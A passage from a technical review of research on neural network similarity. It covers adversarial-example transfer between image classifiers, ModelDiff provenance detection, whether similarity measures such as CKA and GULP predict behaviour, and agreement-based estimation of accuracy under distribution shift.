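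Transfer was more common when the attack targeted ResNet-18 and a third network, DenseNet-121, at the same time. This was harder, and only 3,012 pictures fooled ResNet-18, but 1,058 of those also fooled VGG-16, and the two networks made the same mistake on 80% of the pictures that fooled both. This suggests that the team could sort its old tests with little effort by running each one on all five older classifiers. It could start with the tests that several classifiers fail, since these are more likely to expose faults in the new classifier.

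To test whether transfer depends on similarity, Waseda and colleagues also measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries, the places where a small change to an input changes the network's answer. They built on *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which had found that different models' boundaries lie close together in many directions. They found that networks with closer boundaries shared more failures and more often gave the same wrong answer. But even very similar networks sometimes gave different wrong answers to the same altered picture, and making the alterations larger did not prevent this.

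#### Why altered inputs transfer

One explanation is that networks rely on the same fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that image collections contain faint patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to people. A small alteration can change these patterns without visibly changing the picture. Because the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks are likely to learn some of the same ones, and an alteration that exploits a shared pattern can fool all of them.

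To explain why networks sometimes make different mistakes, Waseda and colleagues altered pictures so that two networks would each give a different wrong answer. On CIFAR-10 this worked more than 90% of the time. They then trained new networks on the altered pictures, using one of the two wrong answers as the label, and tested them on normal pictures with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new networks should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing. Most scored between 50% and 71%, so the altered pictures must have contained useful patterns for both wrong answers, and the two original networks had responded to different ones. However, one of the new networks scored only 10.2%, about the same as guessing.

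The same experiment worked when the two original networks had the same design and starting weights, so chance during training is enough to make two networks use these patterns differently. This limits how far any choice of reference model can guarantee shared faults.

Other differences in training matter more. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared networks trained with different objectives, such as predicting labels or recognising that two altered pictures came from the same original. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between them, which suggests that the fragile patterns are useful only for a particular kind of training. If the team's old classifiers learned from labelled pictures and the new one is built on a network trained another way, the old tests may be less useful than the shared task suggests.

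#### Does measured similarity predict transfer?

Transfer can work better in one direction than the other. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 18 ImageNet classifiers in all 306 ordered pairs. Examples built against VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but the reverse was much less common. Most similarity measures can't predict this difference because they give the same score in both directions. Of the six measures in GIST, only PWCCA can give different scores. Examples from the VGG family also transferred unusually well to other networks, whereas examples from some newer designs may transfer only within their own family. A tester choosing reference models should therefore consider which ones have produced tests that work on many networks, as well as which ones resemble the new network.

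Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a direct link between internal similarity and transfer. They compared 20 image classifiers using CKA, averaged over all combinations of layers. They correlated these scores with the success rates of 14 attacks and found no consistent relationship. Comparing only layers at similar depths made no significant difference.

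For two groups of targeted attacks, a decision tree that used the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network predicted the success rate to within one percentage point for more than 90% of network pairs. With all targeted attacks together, that share fell to 8%. The accurate predictions are weaker evidence for similarity than they appear, because the success rates of those attacks hardly varied between networks and the number of layers nearly identifies a network. The networks in the test pairs also appeared in the training pairs, so the tree could have learned each network's usual rate without relying on similarity.

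The absence of a correlation is also hard to interpret because the CKA scores varied little, all lying between 0.32 and 0.57. Klause and Bunzel also report puzzlingly high success rates for two attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which fooled other networks more than 90% of the time. These attacks look for the smallest change that will fool the network they target, and Waseda and colleagues found that such examples hardly transferred at all, even to an earlier stage of the same network's training. The two studies almost certainly measured different things, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence against the positive correlations in GIST.

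### From shared faults to shared origin

GIST uses the similarity of two networks to predict how they will respond to generated inputs. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses responses to generated inputs to work out whether one network derives from another, for instance because a company has copied a competitor's model or an app contains a model with a known security flaw.

ModelDiff alters ordinary inputs to change the original network's output as much as possible, while also favouring alterations that lead to varied outputs. It then measures how far each network's output moves between the ordinary and altered version of each input. This gives a list of distances for each network. ModelDiff compares two networks by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is close to 1 if the large and small distances occur for the same inputs.

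Suppose that on three inputs, the original network's output moves by distances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. A suspect network with distances of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original, while one with distances of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 has a similarity of 0.30. Each distance compares two outputs of the same network, so the method works even if one network identifies animals and the other identifies flowers. GIST's functional measures can't compare such networks because they require both to have the same set of possible answers.

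Li and colleagues tested ModelDiff on 144 pairs in which one image classifier was derived from the other. Some of the derived networks were fine-tuned or compressed versions of the original, and others were trained on its outputs. They counted a pair as correctly identified only if it scored higher than all 71 comparison pairs of unrelated networks. ModelDiff correctly identified 132 pairs (91.7%). It even identified networks that had lost much of their accuracy after heavy compression.

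In all 12 failures, a network with a different architecture had been trained only on the original's answers. Such a network can do the same task, but it apparently shares too few of the original's particular weaknesses for ModelDiff to detect the connection.

ModelDiff worked best with both ordinary and altered inputs. Using only one kind reduced the number of correct identifications by between 14% and 39%. Li and colleagues explain that unrelated classifiers respond alike to a normal picture of a cat, because any competent classifier recognises cats. Responses near the decision boundary depend more on the history of the particular network. In a version of ModelDiff that had access only to the networks' outputs, altering the inputs too many times made the results worse, because the inputs began to cause errors in unrelated networks as well. This general transfer makes a network's origin harder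 to trace, but a team reusing tests on an unrelated network needs it.

These results give the team a reason to check how developers made the new classifier before looking at any similarity score. If they fine-tuned or compressed one of the five older classifiers, the tests generated for that older classifier are the obvious ones to run first. There is much less reason to expect those tests to work if the new classifier has a different design and only learned from an older classifier's answers.

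## Tests of internal similarity as a predictor of behaviour

Experiments using generated inputs designed to cause failures gave mixed evidence on whether internal similarity predicts shared failures. Other researchers have asked whether networks with similar activations behave alike on ordinary inputs or after a distribution shift.

### Similar activations and similar accuracy

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) judge similarity measures by whether they give a large distance when a change affects what a network can do, and a small one when it does not.

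Two preliminary checks on BERT revealed opposite weaknesses in two popular similarity measures. PWCCA was too sensitive to the random seed. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT copies trained from different seeds as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer within one copy.

CKA was not sensitive enough to damage that lowered accuracy. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components, the separate patterns of variation in a layer's activations, starting with the smallest. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the remaining components. They counted the damage as detected when the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between copies trained with different seeds. On BERT's last layer, CKA detected the damage only after 97% of the components had been deleted, when the probe's accuracy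 had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would score 50%). Procrustes distance detected it with about 85% deleted and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%.

The main test turns this idea into a score:

1. Collect networks or layers that differ in some way, such as the seed.
2. Take the most accurate one as the reference.
3. For each of the others, record its distance from the reference and how much less accurate it is.
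4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists.

The table gives Kendall's tau for some of the comparisons, averaged over layers where the comparison covers whole networks.

| What differs | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and pretraining seed | Film reviews (probe) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Film reviews (probe) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
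| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Seed of an image classifier | Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The high scores in the first two rows come from large changes, such as moving to another layer or deleting most of a layer. The other rows compare whole networks after a distribution shift, which is closer to the problem a tester faces.

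The HANS result is the most useful for a tester. Ding and colleagues used McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned BERT models and the hardest category of HANS, but recorded activations only on familiar MNLI examples. Ranking the models by how far their activations were from those of the model most accurate on HANS ordered 66% to 71% of pairs correctly by HANS accuracy. Activations on familiar data therefore provided some information about failures on unfamiliar data that ordinary test scores had not.

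To use this, a tester must already know which reference model does best on the unfamiliar data. If the reference is mediocre, a network distant from it could be much worse or much better.

The last three rows form what Ding and colleagues call a challenge set. They used 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds, and 100 image classifiers tested on 19 kinds of corruption, such as added noise. They summarise the results by saying that no measure did better than chance. The detailed results are slightly better, because Ding and colleagues report a lack of statistical significance only for the sentences with numbers, and in most layers rather than all. But even on antonyms, the measures ordered only 58% to 59% of pairs correctly.

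Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in these cases than on HANS, or that differences from pretraining are hard to separate from those from fine-tuning. The HANS models may also have been unusually easy to tell apart, because they include groups that solve the task in different ways.

### A wider comparison of measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark with 24 similarity measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (collections of linked items). Five of its six tests compare the networks' final hidden layers.

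Two tests are "grounded by prediction". Both compare networks that differ only in seed. One checks whether pairs with similar activations also have similar accuracy, and the other checks whether they give similar outputs on individual inputs.

The other four tests are "grounded by design". For three of them, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of networks so that the groups ought to differ from one another, then checked whether a measure rated networks from the same group as more alike. The groups differed in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial clue revealed the label, or how heavily the researchers altered the training inputs. The fourth test checks whether a measure rates neighbouring layers of a network as more alike than distant ones.

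The table shows results for BERT on film reviews and, after the slash, for a ResNet18 image classifier on 100 ImageNet categories. One of the measures, Jaccard similarity, finds the inputs with the closest activations to a given input in each network and measures how much the two sets overlap. The accuracy, outputs and layer order rows report Spearman's rank correlation. The other rows report a score that reaches 1 if the measure rates every same-group pair as more similar than every mixed pair.

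| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Similar outputs | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Artificial clue | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Altered inputs | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
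| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No measure was best overall. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs, while Jaccard similarity ranked first on images. PWCCA was the best measure on HANS, but in these tests it had a negative correlation for BERT, meaning that pairs with higher PWCCA similarity tended to differ more in accuracy.

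Similarity in accuracy was the hardest to predict. In the three examples that Klabunde and colleagues report in detail, none of the 24 measures had a correlation above 0.42 with it. Similarity in outputs was somewhat easier to predict, with correlations of up to 0.63.

Several measures were much better at detecting how an image classifier had been trained. All four in the table almost perfectly separated image classifiers by how much they relied on an artificial clue. If the team suspected its new classifier relied on a particular clue, such as a watermark, it could train reference models with and without that clue and see which ones the new classifier resembles. Judging by the BERT scores, this would be less reliable for text.

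### Why activations and answers come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study the problem in networks simple enough to analyse exactly. A two-layer linear network multiplies an input x by a table of weights W₁ to get its hidden activations, then multiplies those by W₂ to get its output. For any reversible mixing Q of the hidden neurons,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

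so the activations change but the output does not. This leaves a great deal of freedom. Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still correctly placed the items in a hierarchy.

Networks with identical hidden activations can also behave differently, because changing W₂ alone changes the output but not the hidden activations. If a developer swapped the final weights for "dog" and "cat" in a classifier, its hidden layers would stay the same, but it would give the label "cat" to every dog it used to label correctly.

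The two-neuron layer used earlier to compare the measures shows how badly a similarity score can mislead about behaviour. Tripling the second neuron lowered CKA to 0.78, yet the network's answers stay the same if the next layer divides its weights for that neuron by three. If the second neuron's activations on the last two inputs were 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 1 and −1, deleting it would make those inputs indistinguishable, because the first neuron is zero on both, but CKA between the layers before and after the deletion would be 0.99995. CKA gives most weight to the largest variations in activation, whereas the next layer can amplify small ones.

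*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicate neurons alone can make CKA approach zero for networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network has ten copies of the first neuron in the original example layer, and another has ten copies of the second. Dividing each copy's outgoing weights by ten keeps the two networks' outputs identical, but their CKA is 2 × 10/(10² + 1), or about 0.20. With 100 copies, it is 0.02.

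Training might not produce such odd arrangements, so Braun and colleagues also ask when a network's activations must reflect its task. If a linear network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, the training data fix the similarities between its hidden activations, which can then vary only by a rotation or reflection. Networks that tolerate random noise in their weights also need activations that reflect the task. A network can tolerate noise in its inputs, or have low error on new data, without such activations. Two networks can therefore both generalise well with quite different activations. The proofs cover only linear networks, but simulations of nonlinear ones followed the same pattern.

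Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) ask in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* whether networks with nearly identical outputs must have similar activations. They study networks that compare their final hidden activations with one vector per possible answer and turn the results into probabilities, as language models and most classifiers do. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and at least one makes full use of its hidden dimensions, then one network's activations must be an invertible linear transformation of the other's.

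This no longer holds if the probabilities are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the average KL divergence between two networks can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation makes their activations match. Suppose one classifier places dog pictures near cats, and another places them near trucks. Both give "dog" a probability of 99.99%. They differ in how they split the remaining 0.01%, which has almost no effect on the KL divergence. Something similar seems to happen in practice, since some CIFAR-10 classifiers that performed similarly well had very different activations.

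Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, so that tiny probabilities still count. If this distance between two networks is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their activations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of hidden dimensions. In synthetic experiments, wider networks tended to be closer by this measure and to have more similar activations.

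For the team, a low or high similarity score between the new classifier and a trusted one is therefore weak evidence of whether the two behave alike. A high score is stronger evidence only if it covers the parts of the activations that the classifier uses.

### A distance with a guarantee

*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) instead defines a distance based on what can be predicted from the activations. It considers ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of activations. The weights are chosen to minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights.

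Suppose we fit one such predictor to network A's activations and another to B's, for the same task and with the same λ. If their predictions are p_A and p_B, the GULP distance is

d = max √(average of (p_A − p_B)²)

where the maximum is over all tasks whose target values have an average square of at most 1. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that this equals a formula that uses only the variances and correlations of the neurons, so a tester can calculate it without labels or any particular task.

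The GULP distance also limits how much the two predictors' errors can differ. If A's predictor has a root-mean-square error of 0.3 on some task and the distance is 0.1, a tester knows before fitting B's predictor that its error must lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

The guarantee applies to new predictors fitted to the activations, whereas the team mainly wants to know the accuracy of the classifier's existing final layer. It also covers only predicted numbers, not the categories chosen from them, and holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as those used to calculate the distance. Estimating the distance takes more inputs if λ is small, because the bound on the sampling error grows with 1/λ³.

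Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 ImageNet classifiers. They assigned a random number to each of 5,000 pictures, fitted a ridge regression to predict those numbers from each classifier's activations, and compared the regressions' predictions on other pictures. For every ridge penalty λ they tried, GULP with the same λ tracked the differences in predictions better than CKA, PWCCA or ordinary canonical correlation did. This confirms that GULP works for ridge regression, the kind of predictor used to define it. GULP did not help predict similarity in classifiers' own accuracy in ReSi, where the correlations were −0.27 on graphs, −0.36 on text and 0.02 on images.

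### Vouching for a new network

Ehsani Oskouie, Levine and Sarrafzadeh (2024), in *Exploring Cross-model Neuronal Correlations in the Context of Predicting Model Performance*, propose predicting a new network's performance from its internal similarity to a trusted network. For each neuron in the new network, their method finds the neuron in the trusted network whose output correlates with it most strongly. It divides that correlation by one plus the difference between the two neurons' layer numbers, repeats the search in the other direction, and averages the results. They argue that if the trusted network is accurate and robust, a high score strongly indicates that the new one is too, though they concede that the inference "is not entirely precise".

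Their experiments on large networks do not test this claim. They compared ImageNet classifiers within three families, using ten pictures and one layer per network, and measured neither accuracy on new data nor robustness. They reason that networks of similar depth scored as more alike, and that deeper networks are generally more robust. But the pattern in depth is unreliable, since the closest match for ResNet-152 was ResNet-34, not ResNet-101, and the closest match for DenseNet-201 was DenseNet-121.

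Ten pictures are also too few for a method that searches for the best match. If each neuron's ten outputs were independent random draws from a bell curve, the best of 100 candidates would typically have a correlation of about 0.74 with a given neuron, and the best of 1,000 about 0.86. The reported scores were 0.70 to 0.78 for pairs of DenseNets and 0.81 to 0.83 for pairs of EfficientNets. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that CKA can also be spuriously high when there are few inputs.

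Experiments on small networks come closer to testing whether internal similarity predicts behaviour. Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues compared simple classifiers of digits, clothing and Japanese characters, and noted that the network with the lowest scores was also less accurate and less robust. But that network had five hidden layers, while the other fully connected ones had one or two. The formula lowers the score for matches between different layers, so this network would tend to score low however well it performed.

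A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take many public networks whose accuracy on shifted data they already know and check whether the score ranks them in order of that accuracy, as Ding and colleagues did for other measures.

### Whether similarity carries over to other data

In *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) found that image models that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on others. They calculated CKA for every pair of 64 models on each of 23 datasets. The correlation between the pairs' scores on one dataset and their scores on another averaged 0.76.

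Ciernik and colleagues found that consistency depended mainly on how the models had learned. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without labels, and lowest between models trained on labelled pictures and models trained to match pictures to captions. Similarity scores on some datasets, including aircraft photographs and medical images, matched those on few other datasets. A team with unusual pictures should therefore measure similarity on those pictures.

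Ciernik and colleagues also found that whether similar models had similar accuracy depended on the dataset. The relationship was strong on datasets of one kind of thing, such as flowers, where no pair of highly accurate models had low similarity. It was weak on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of things, and many pairs of accurate models there were dissimilar. They suggest that pictures in such broad datasets contain more background clues, which let models succeed in different ways. On specialised datasets, such as medical images, there was little or no relationship.

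Similarity appears to predict behaviour better in these results than in those from ReSi, at least on some datasets. One likely reason is that the 64 models differed in design, size and training, so there were larger differences to detect than among networks that differ only in seed. That variety is closer to the team's situation. The team could check whether the relationship holds for its task by comparing its five reference models, though these form only ten pairs.

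### Predicting where networks differ

A single similarity score for two networks cannot show which inputs they differ on. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures internal agreement separately for each new picture. It finds the 50 ImageNet training pictures whose activations are closest to the new picture's in one model, does the same in several other models, and records the average overlap. If a photograph of a fox has mostly foxes as neighbours in one model and mostly dogs in another, the overlap is low.

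Ma and colleagues then trained a small network to predict this overlap from the first model's activations alone. On new ImageNet pictures, the correlation between predicted and measured overlap was between 0.70 and 0.77, depending on the models. It was still 0.58 for predicting agreement among three models from the activations of a fourth. So one model's activations contain some information about which pictures models represent differently.

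Predictions became less accurate on unfamiliar pictures. Without retraining, the correlation ranged from 0.41 on satellite images to 0.66 on aircraft. On ImageNet pictures, it was 0.73 with mild added noise and 0.39 with severe noise.

The link to wrong answers was weaker still. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers on one model's activations for nine datasets, and compared predicted disagreement with a measure of error that accounts for the classifier's confidence. The average Kendall's tau was 0.21, slightly above the 0.18 for measured disagreement. They did not compare predicted disagreement with the classifier's own confidence, which a tester already has. At 0.21, predicted disagreement would rank about 60% of pairs of pictures correctly by risk. That might help the team decide which pictures to label first, but it is far too weak for estimating how many the classifier gets wrong.

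## Collections of models on shifted data

On unfamiliar pictures, a classifier's disagreement with a retrained copy can be far lower than its error, as the PACS results showed. A tester with more models can also measure how their agreement changes between familiar and unfamiliar data, and use the change to estimate how far accuracy has fallen. The team is in a good position to try this because it has six classifiers, including the new one, and can measure the accuracy of all six on the labelled pictures it used to test the older five. It lacks labels only for the pictures from the new setting.

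### Accuracy before and after a shift

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models on familiar data and on shifted data. When they plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, the points lay close to a straight line for many shifts. Existing theory only limited how far apart the two accuracies could be, so a broad cloud of points was also possible.

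The line is straightest on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point with a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%, so the scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain.

One of the shifts was CIFAR-10.2, a new set of pictures collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10. For 1,060 models, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in probit-scaled accuracy on the new pictures (R² = 0.997). For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years, R² was 0.984. Changing a model's design, settings, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the same line. Older methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, fell on the same line as neural networks.

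A simple case shows why a straight line might appear on this scale. Suppose the inputs from two categories form two round clouds with centres at μ and −μ and a spread of σ. A linear classifier separates them along some direction θ (of length 1), and its accuracy is

Φ(θ·μ / σ)

so the probit of its accuracy is θ·μ/σ. If a shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, the probit becomes α/γ times its old value, whatever direction the classifier uses. All linear classifiers therefore lie on a line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls from a probit of 1.64 to 1.15, which is 87.5% accuracy. Miller and colleagues also let the centres move in a random direction. This hardly matters when the inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost at right angles to any θ that the classifier already uses.

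The argument fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. R² was 0.44 with ordinary random noise and 0.93 with noise that varied in the same directions as the pictures.

Camelyon17 and iWildCam were also exceptions. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images for testing whether models can spot tumours, and its shifted data come from a different hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar data had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. A team therefore can't assume that its classifiers share a line, and fitting one would require labels for the new pictures.

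### Estimating the line from agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to fit the line without those labels. For each pair of networks, they plotted how often the two agreed on familiar inputs against how often they agreed on shifted inputs. The agreement rates lay on a line when the accuracies did, and not otherwise. When both lay on lines, the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

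Their simpler method, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Convert every pair's agreement rates on familiar and shifted data to probits.
2. Fit a straight line, with slope a and intercept b, to these points.
3. For each model, calculate a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b, and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose the team applies this to the new classifier and two older ones, E and F. On the old labelled pictures, the new classifier, E and F have accuracies of 90%, 95% and 85%, with probits of 1.28, 1.64 and 1.04. The table gives the agreement rates, with probits in brackets.

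| Pair | Agreement on old pictures | Agreement on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier and E | 90.3% (1.30) | 79.4% (0.82) |
| E and F | 87.5% (1.15) | 77.6% (0.76) |
| New classifier and F | 84.1% (1.00) | 71.9% (0.58) |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2. For the new classifier, 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.2 is about 0.82, so its estimated accuracy on the new pictures is 79.5%.

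ALine-S uses the new classifier's own agreement rates only to help fit the line. A second method, ALine-D, uses them directly. For each pair, it estimates the average probit of the two models' accuracies on the shifted data as

Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) + a · (average probit of familiar accuracy − Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement))

This average is 0.82 + 0.8 × (1.46 − 1.30) = 0.95 for the new classifier and E, 0.91 for E and F, and 0.71 for the new classifier and F. The three averages determine the three classifiers' probits, and the new classifier's is 0.95 + 0.71 − 0.91 = 0.75. This lowers its estimated accuracy to about 77%, because it agreed with both older classifiers slightly less than the line predicted. With more than three models, ALine-D finds the accuracies that best fit all the pairs.

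The bracketed part of the formula is the main improvement on Jiang and colleagues' method, which assumes that agreement equals accuracy. In the example, the new classifier and E agree on 90.3% of the old pictures, but their average accuracy is 92.5%. ALine-D measures this gap where labels exist and assumes that the shift rescales it by the slope a. It therefore does not need a calibrated ensemble and works for networks of different designs.

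### How accurate the estimates were

Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. The table gives the average error of several methods for estimating accuracy, in percentage points. "Direct agreement" uses the rate at which two models agree as the estimate of their accuracy. ATC (average thresholded confidence) needs only one model. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on familiar inputs. The share of shifted inputs above the same threshold is then the estimate of its accuracy on shifted data.

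| Shifted data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Direct agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new pictures) | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new pictures) | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 (new pictures) | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images, later years | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 (cells, new lab batches) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
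| iWildCam (new cameras) | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

ALine-D was much better than direct agreement on most shifts, but often only slightly better than ATC. ATC did worst on models with low accuracy, whereas ALine-D worked about equally well on accurate and inaccurate ones.

Baek and colleagues say the error is at most two points when agreement is on the line, but their own results do not quite support this. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement and accuracy both followed almost perfectly straight lines, with slopes of 0.84 and 0.77. For a network with 95% accuracy on familiar data, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line predicts 83.6%. On CIFAR-10.1, where the slopes nearly matched, the predictions are 88.6% and 87.9%. A tester without labels would have seen an equally convincing agreement line in both cases.

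As Baek and colleagues expected, the method performed worse on Camelyon17 and iWildCam because neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line on those datasets. A tester could at least have noticed the problem from the low R² for agreement, which was 0.23 on Camelyon17 and 0.42 on iWildCam. About half of the iWildCam networks were pretrained. Miller and colleagues had found separate lines for pretrained networks and those trained without pretraining, so mixing the two groups may have weakened the correlation.

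ALine-D requires at least three models, and Baek and colleagues report good results with fewer than 15 when agreement is on the line. They also tried copies of one network saved at different stages of a single training run. The estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2, so a team with only one classifier could use the method if it saved such copies.

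The match between the two lines seems to be specific to neural networks. For random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and most other methods, agreement often followed a different line from accuracy. The team should leave out any older classifiers that are not neural networks.

### Why the lines might match

Accuracy on the line does not imply agreement on the line. One might expect the accuracy and agreement lines to match for very good networks, because agreement with a perfect classifier equals accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that they also match for pairs of poor networks.

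Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, study the question in a setting where they can calculate the answer. Their models have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The models predict a number, so disagreement and error are average squared differences, as in Eaton and colleagues' proof. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the true value is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The shift changes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The results hold in the limit as the numbers of input dimensions, training examples and hidden units grow in proportion.

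Suppose the models have more hidden units than training examples and training imposes no penalty on large weights. Lee and colleagues prove that as the number of hidden units varies,

shifted disagreement = a · familiar disagreement + b

if the two models have separate random weights, whether or not they share training examples. Error follows a line with the same slope a, but the intercept can differ. If the slope is 2, the disagreement line has an intercept of 0 and the error line has an intercept of 0.05, then a model with a familiar error of 0.10 has a shifted error of 0.25, but the disagreement line predicts 0.20. Every estimate would be wrong by the same amount, and nothing in the disagreement rates would reveal it.

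The line is only approximate when training includes a penalty on large weights. There is no line when the models have fewer hidden units than training examples, or when two models share the random weights of the hidden layer and differ only in their training examples.

The models in this theory still differ greatly from the networks that testers use, because they predict numbers rather than categories and their hidden layer is not trained. The theory does show that the slopes can match without calibration, and that they do not always match.

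### Fine-tuned models

Developers now often build a classifier by fine-tuning a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data. Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model might be too similar for the method to work. If they agree about as often on shifted data as on familiar data, the tester will conclude that accuracy has hardly fallen, even if it has fallen substantially.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of making the copies differ: giving each copy different random starting weights in its final layer (the "head"), changing the order of the training examples, and training each copy on its own random tenth of the data. The experiments used CLIP, which learned to match pictures to captions, and two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. For CLIP, the main experiments trained only the head.

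The table shows the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score.

| What differs between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | SNLI (sentence pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Choice of examples | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

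Only random heads made the copies differ enough on shifted data for the agreement line to match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, agreement still followed a line, but it was close to the diagonal, meaning the copies agreed nearly as often on shifted data as on unshifted data.

This differs from Jiang and colleagues' results for networks trained from scratch, where separate training data produced the most disagreement. But they trained their networks for a long time and compared them on familiar data. Fine-tuned copies stay close to their foundation model, so the source of randomness matters more. The effect was also weaker when fine-tuning adjusted all the weights and not just the head.

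Testers can also compare fine-tuned versions of different foundation models. For language tasks, models based on OPT, GPT and Llama all lay on the same line, even though their pretraining text differed. With these models, ALine-D's error on the Amazon questions was 3.6%, compared with 24% for ATC. Vision models with different pretraining can lie on different lines, so pooling them requires more care.

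These comparisons leave out shifts on which R² for agreement was 0.95 or lower, including Camelyon17 and iWildCam. This is reasonable because a tester could apply the same filter without labels, but the method therefore gives no reliable estimate for some of the hardest cases. The method also did not reliably predict the accuracy of CLIP-style models used without fine-tuning. The study did not cover long written answers, and its language models, the largest with 7 billion weights, are small and old by current standards.

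### When the check itself fails

Baek and colleagues present a linear relationship between models' agreement on the original data and on shifted data as evidence that their accuracy on the two is also linearly related. This cannot hold for every shift, because a change in the correct labels, such as a hospital's new definition of a tumour, affects the models' error but not their agreement.

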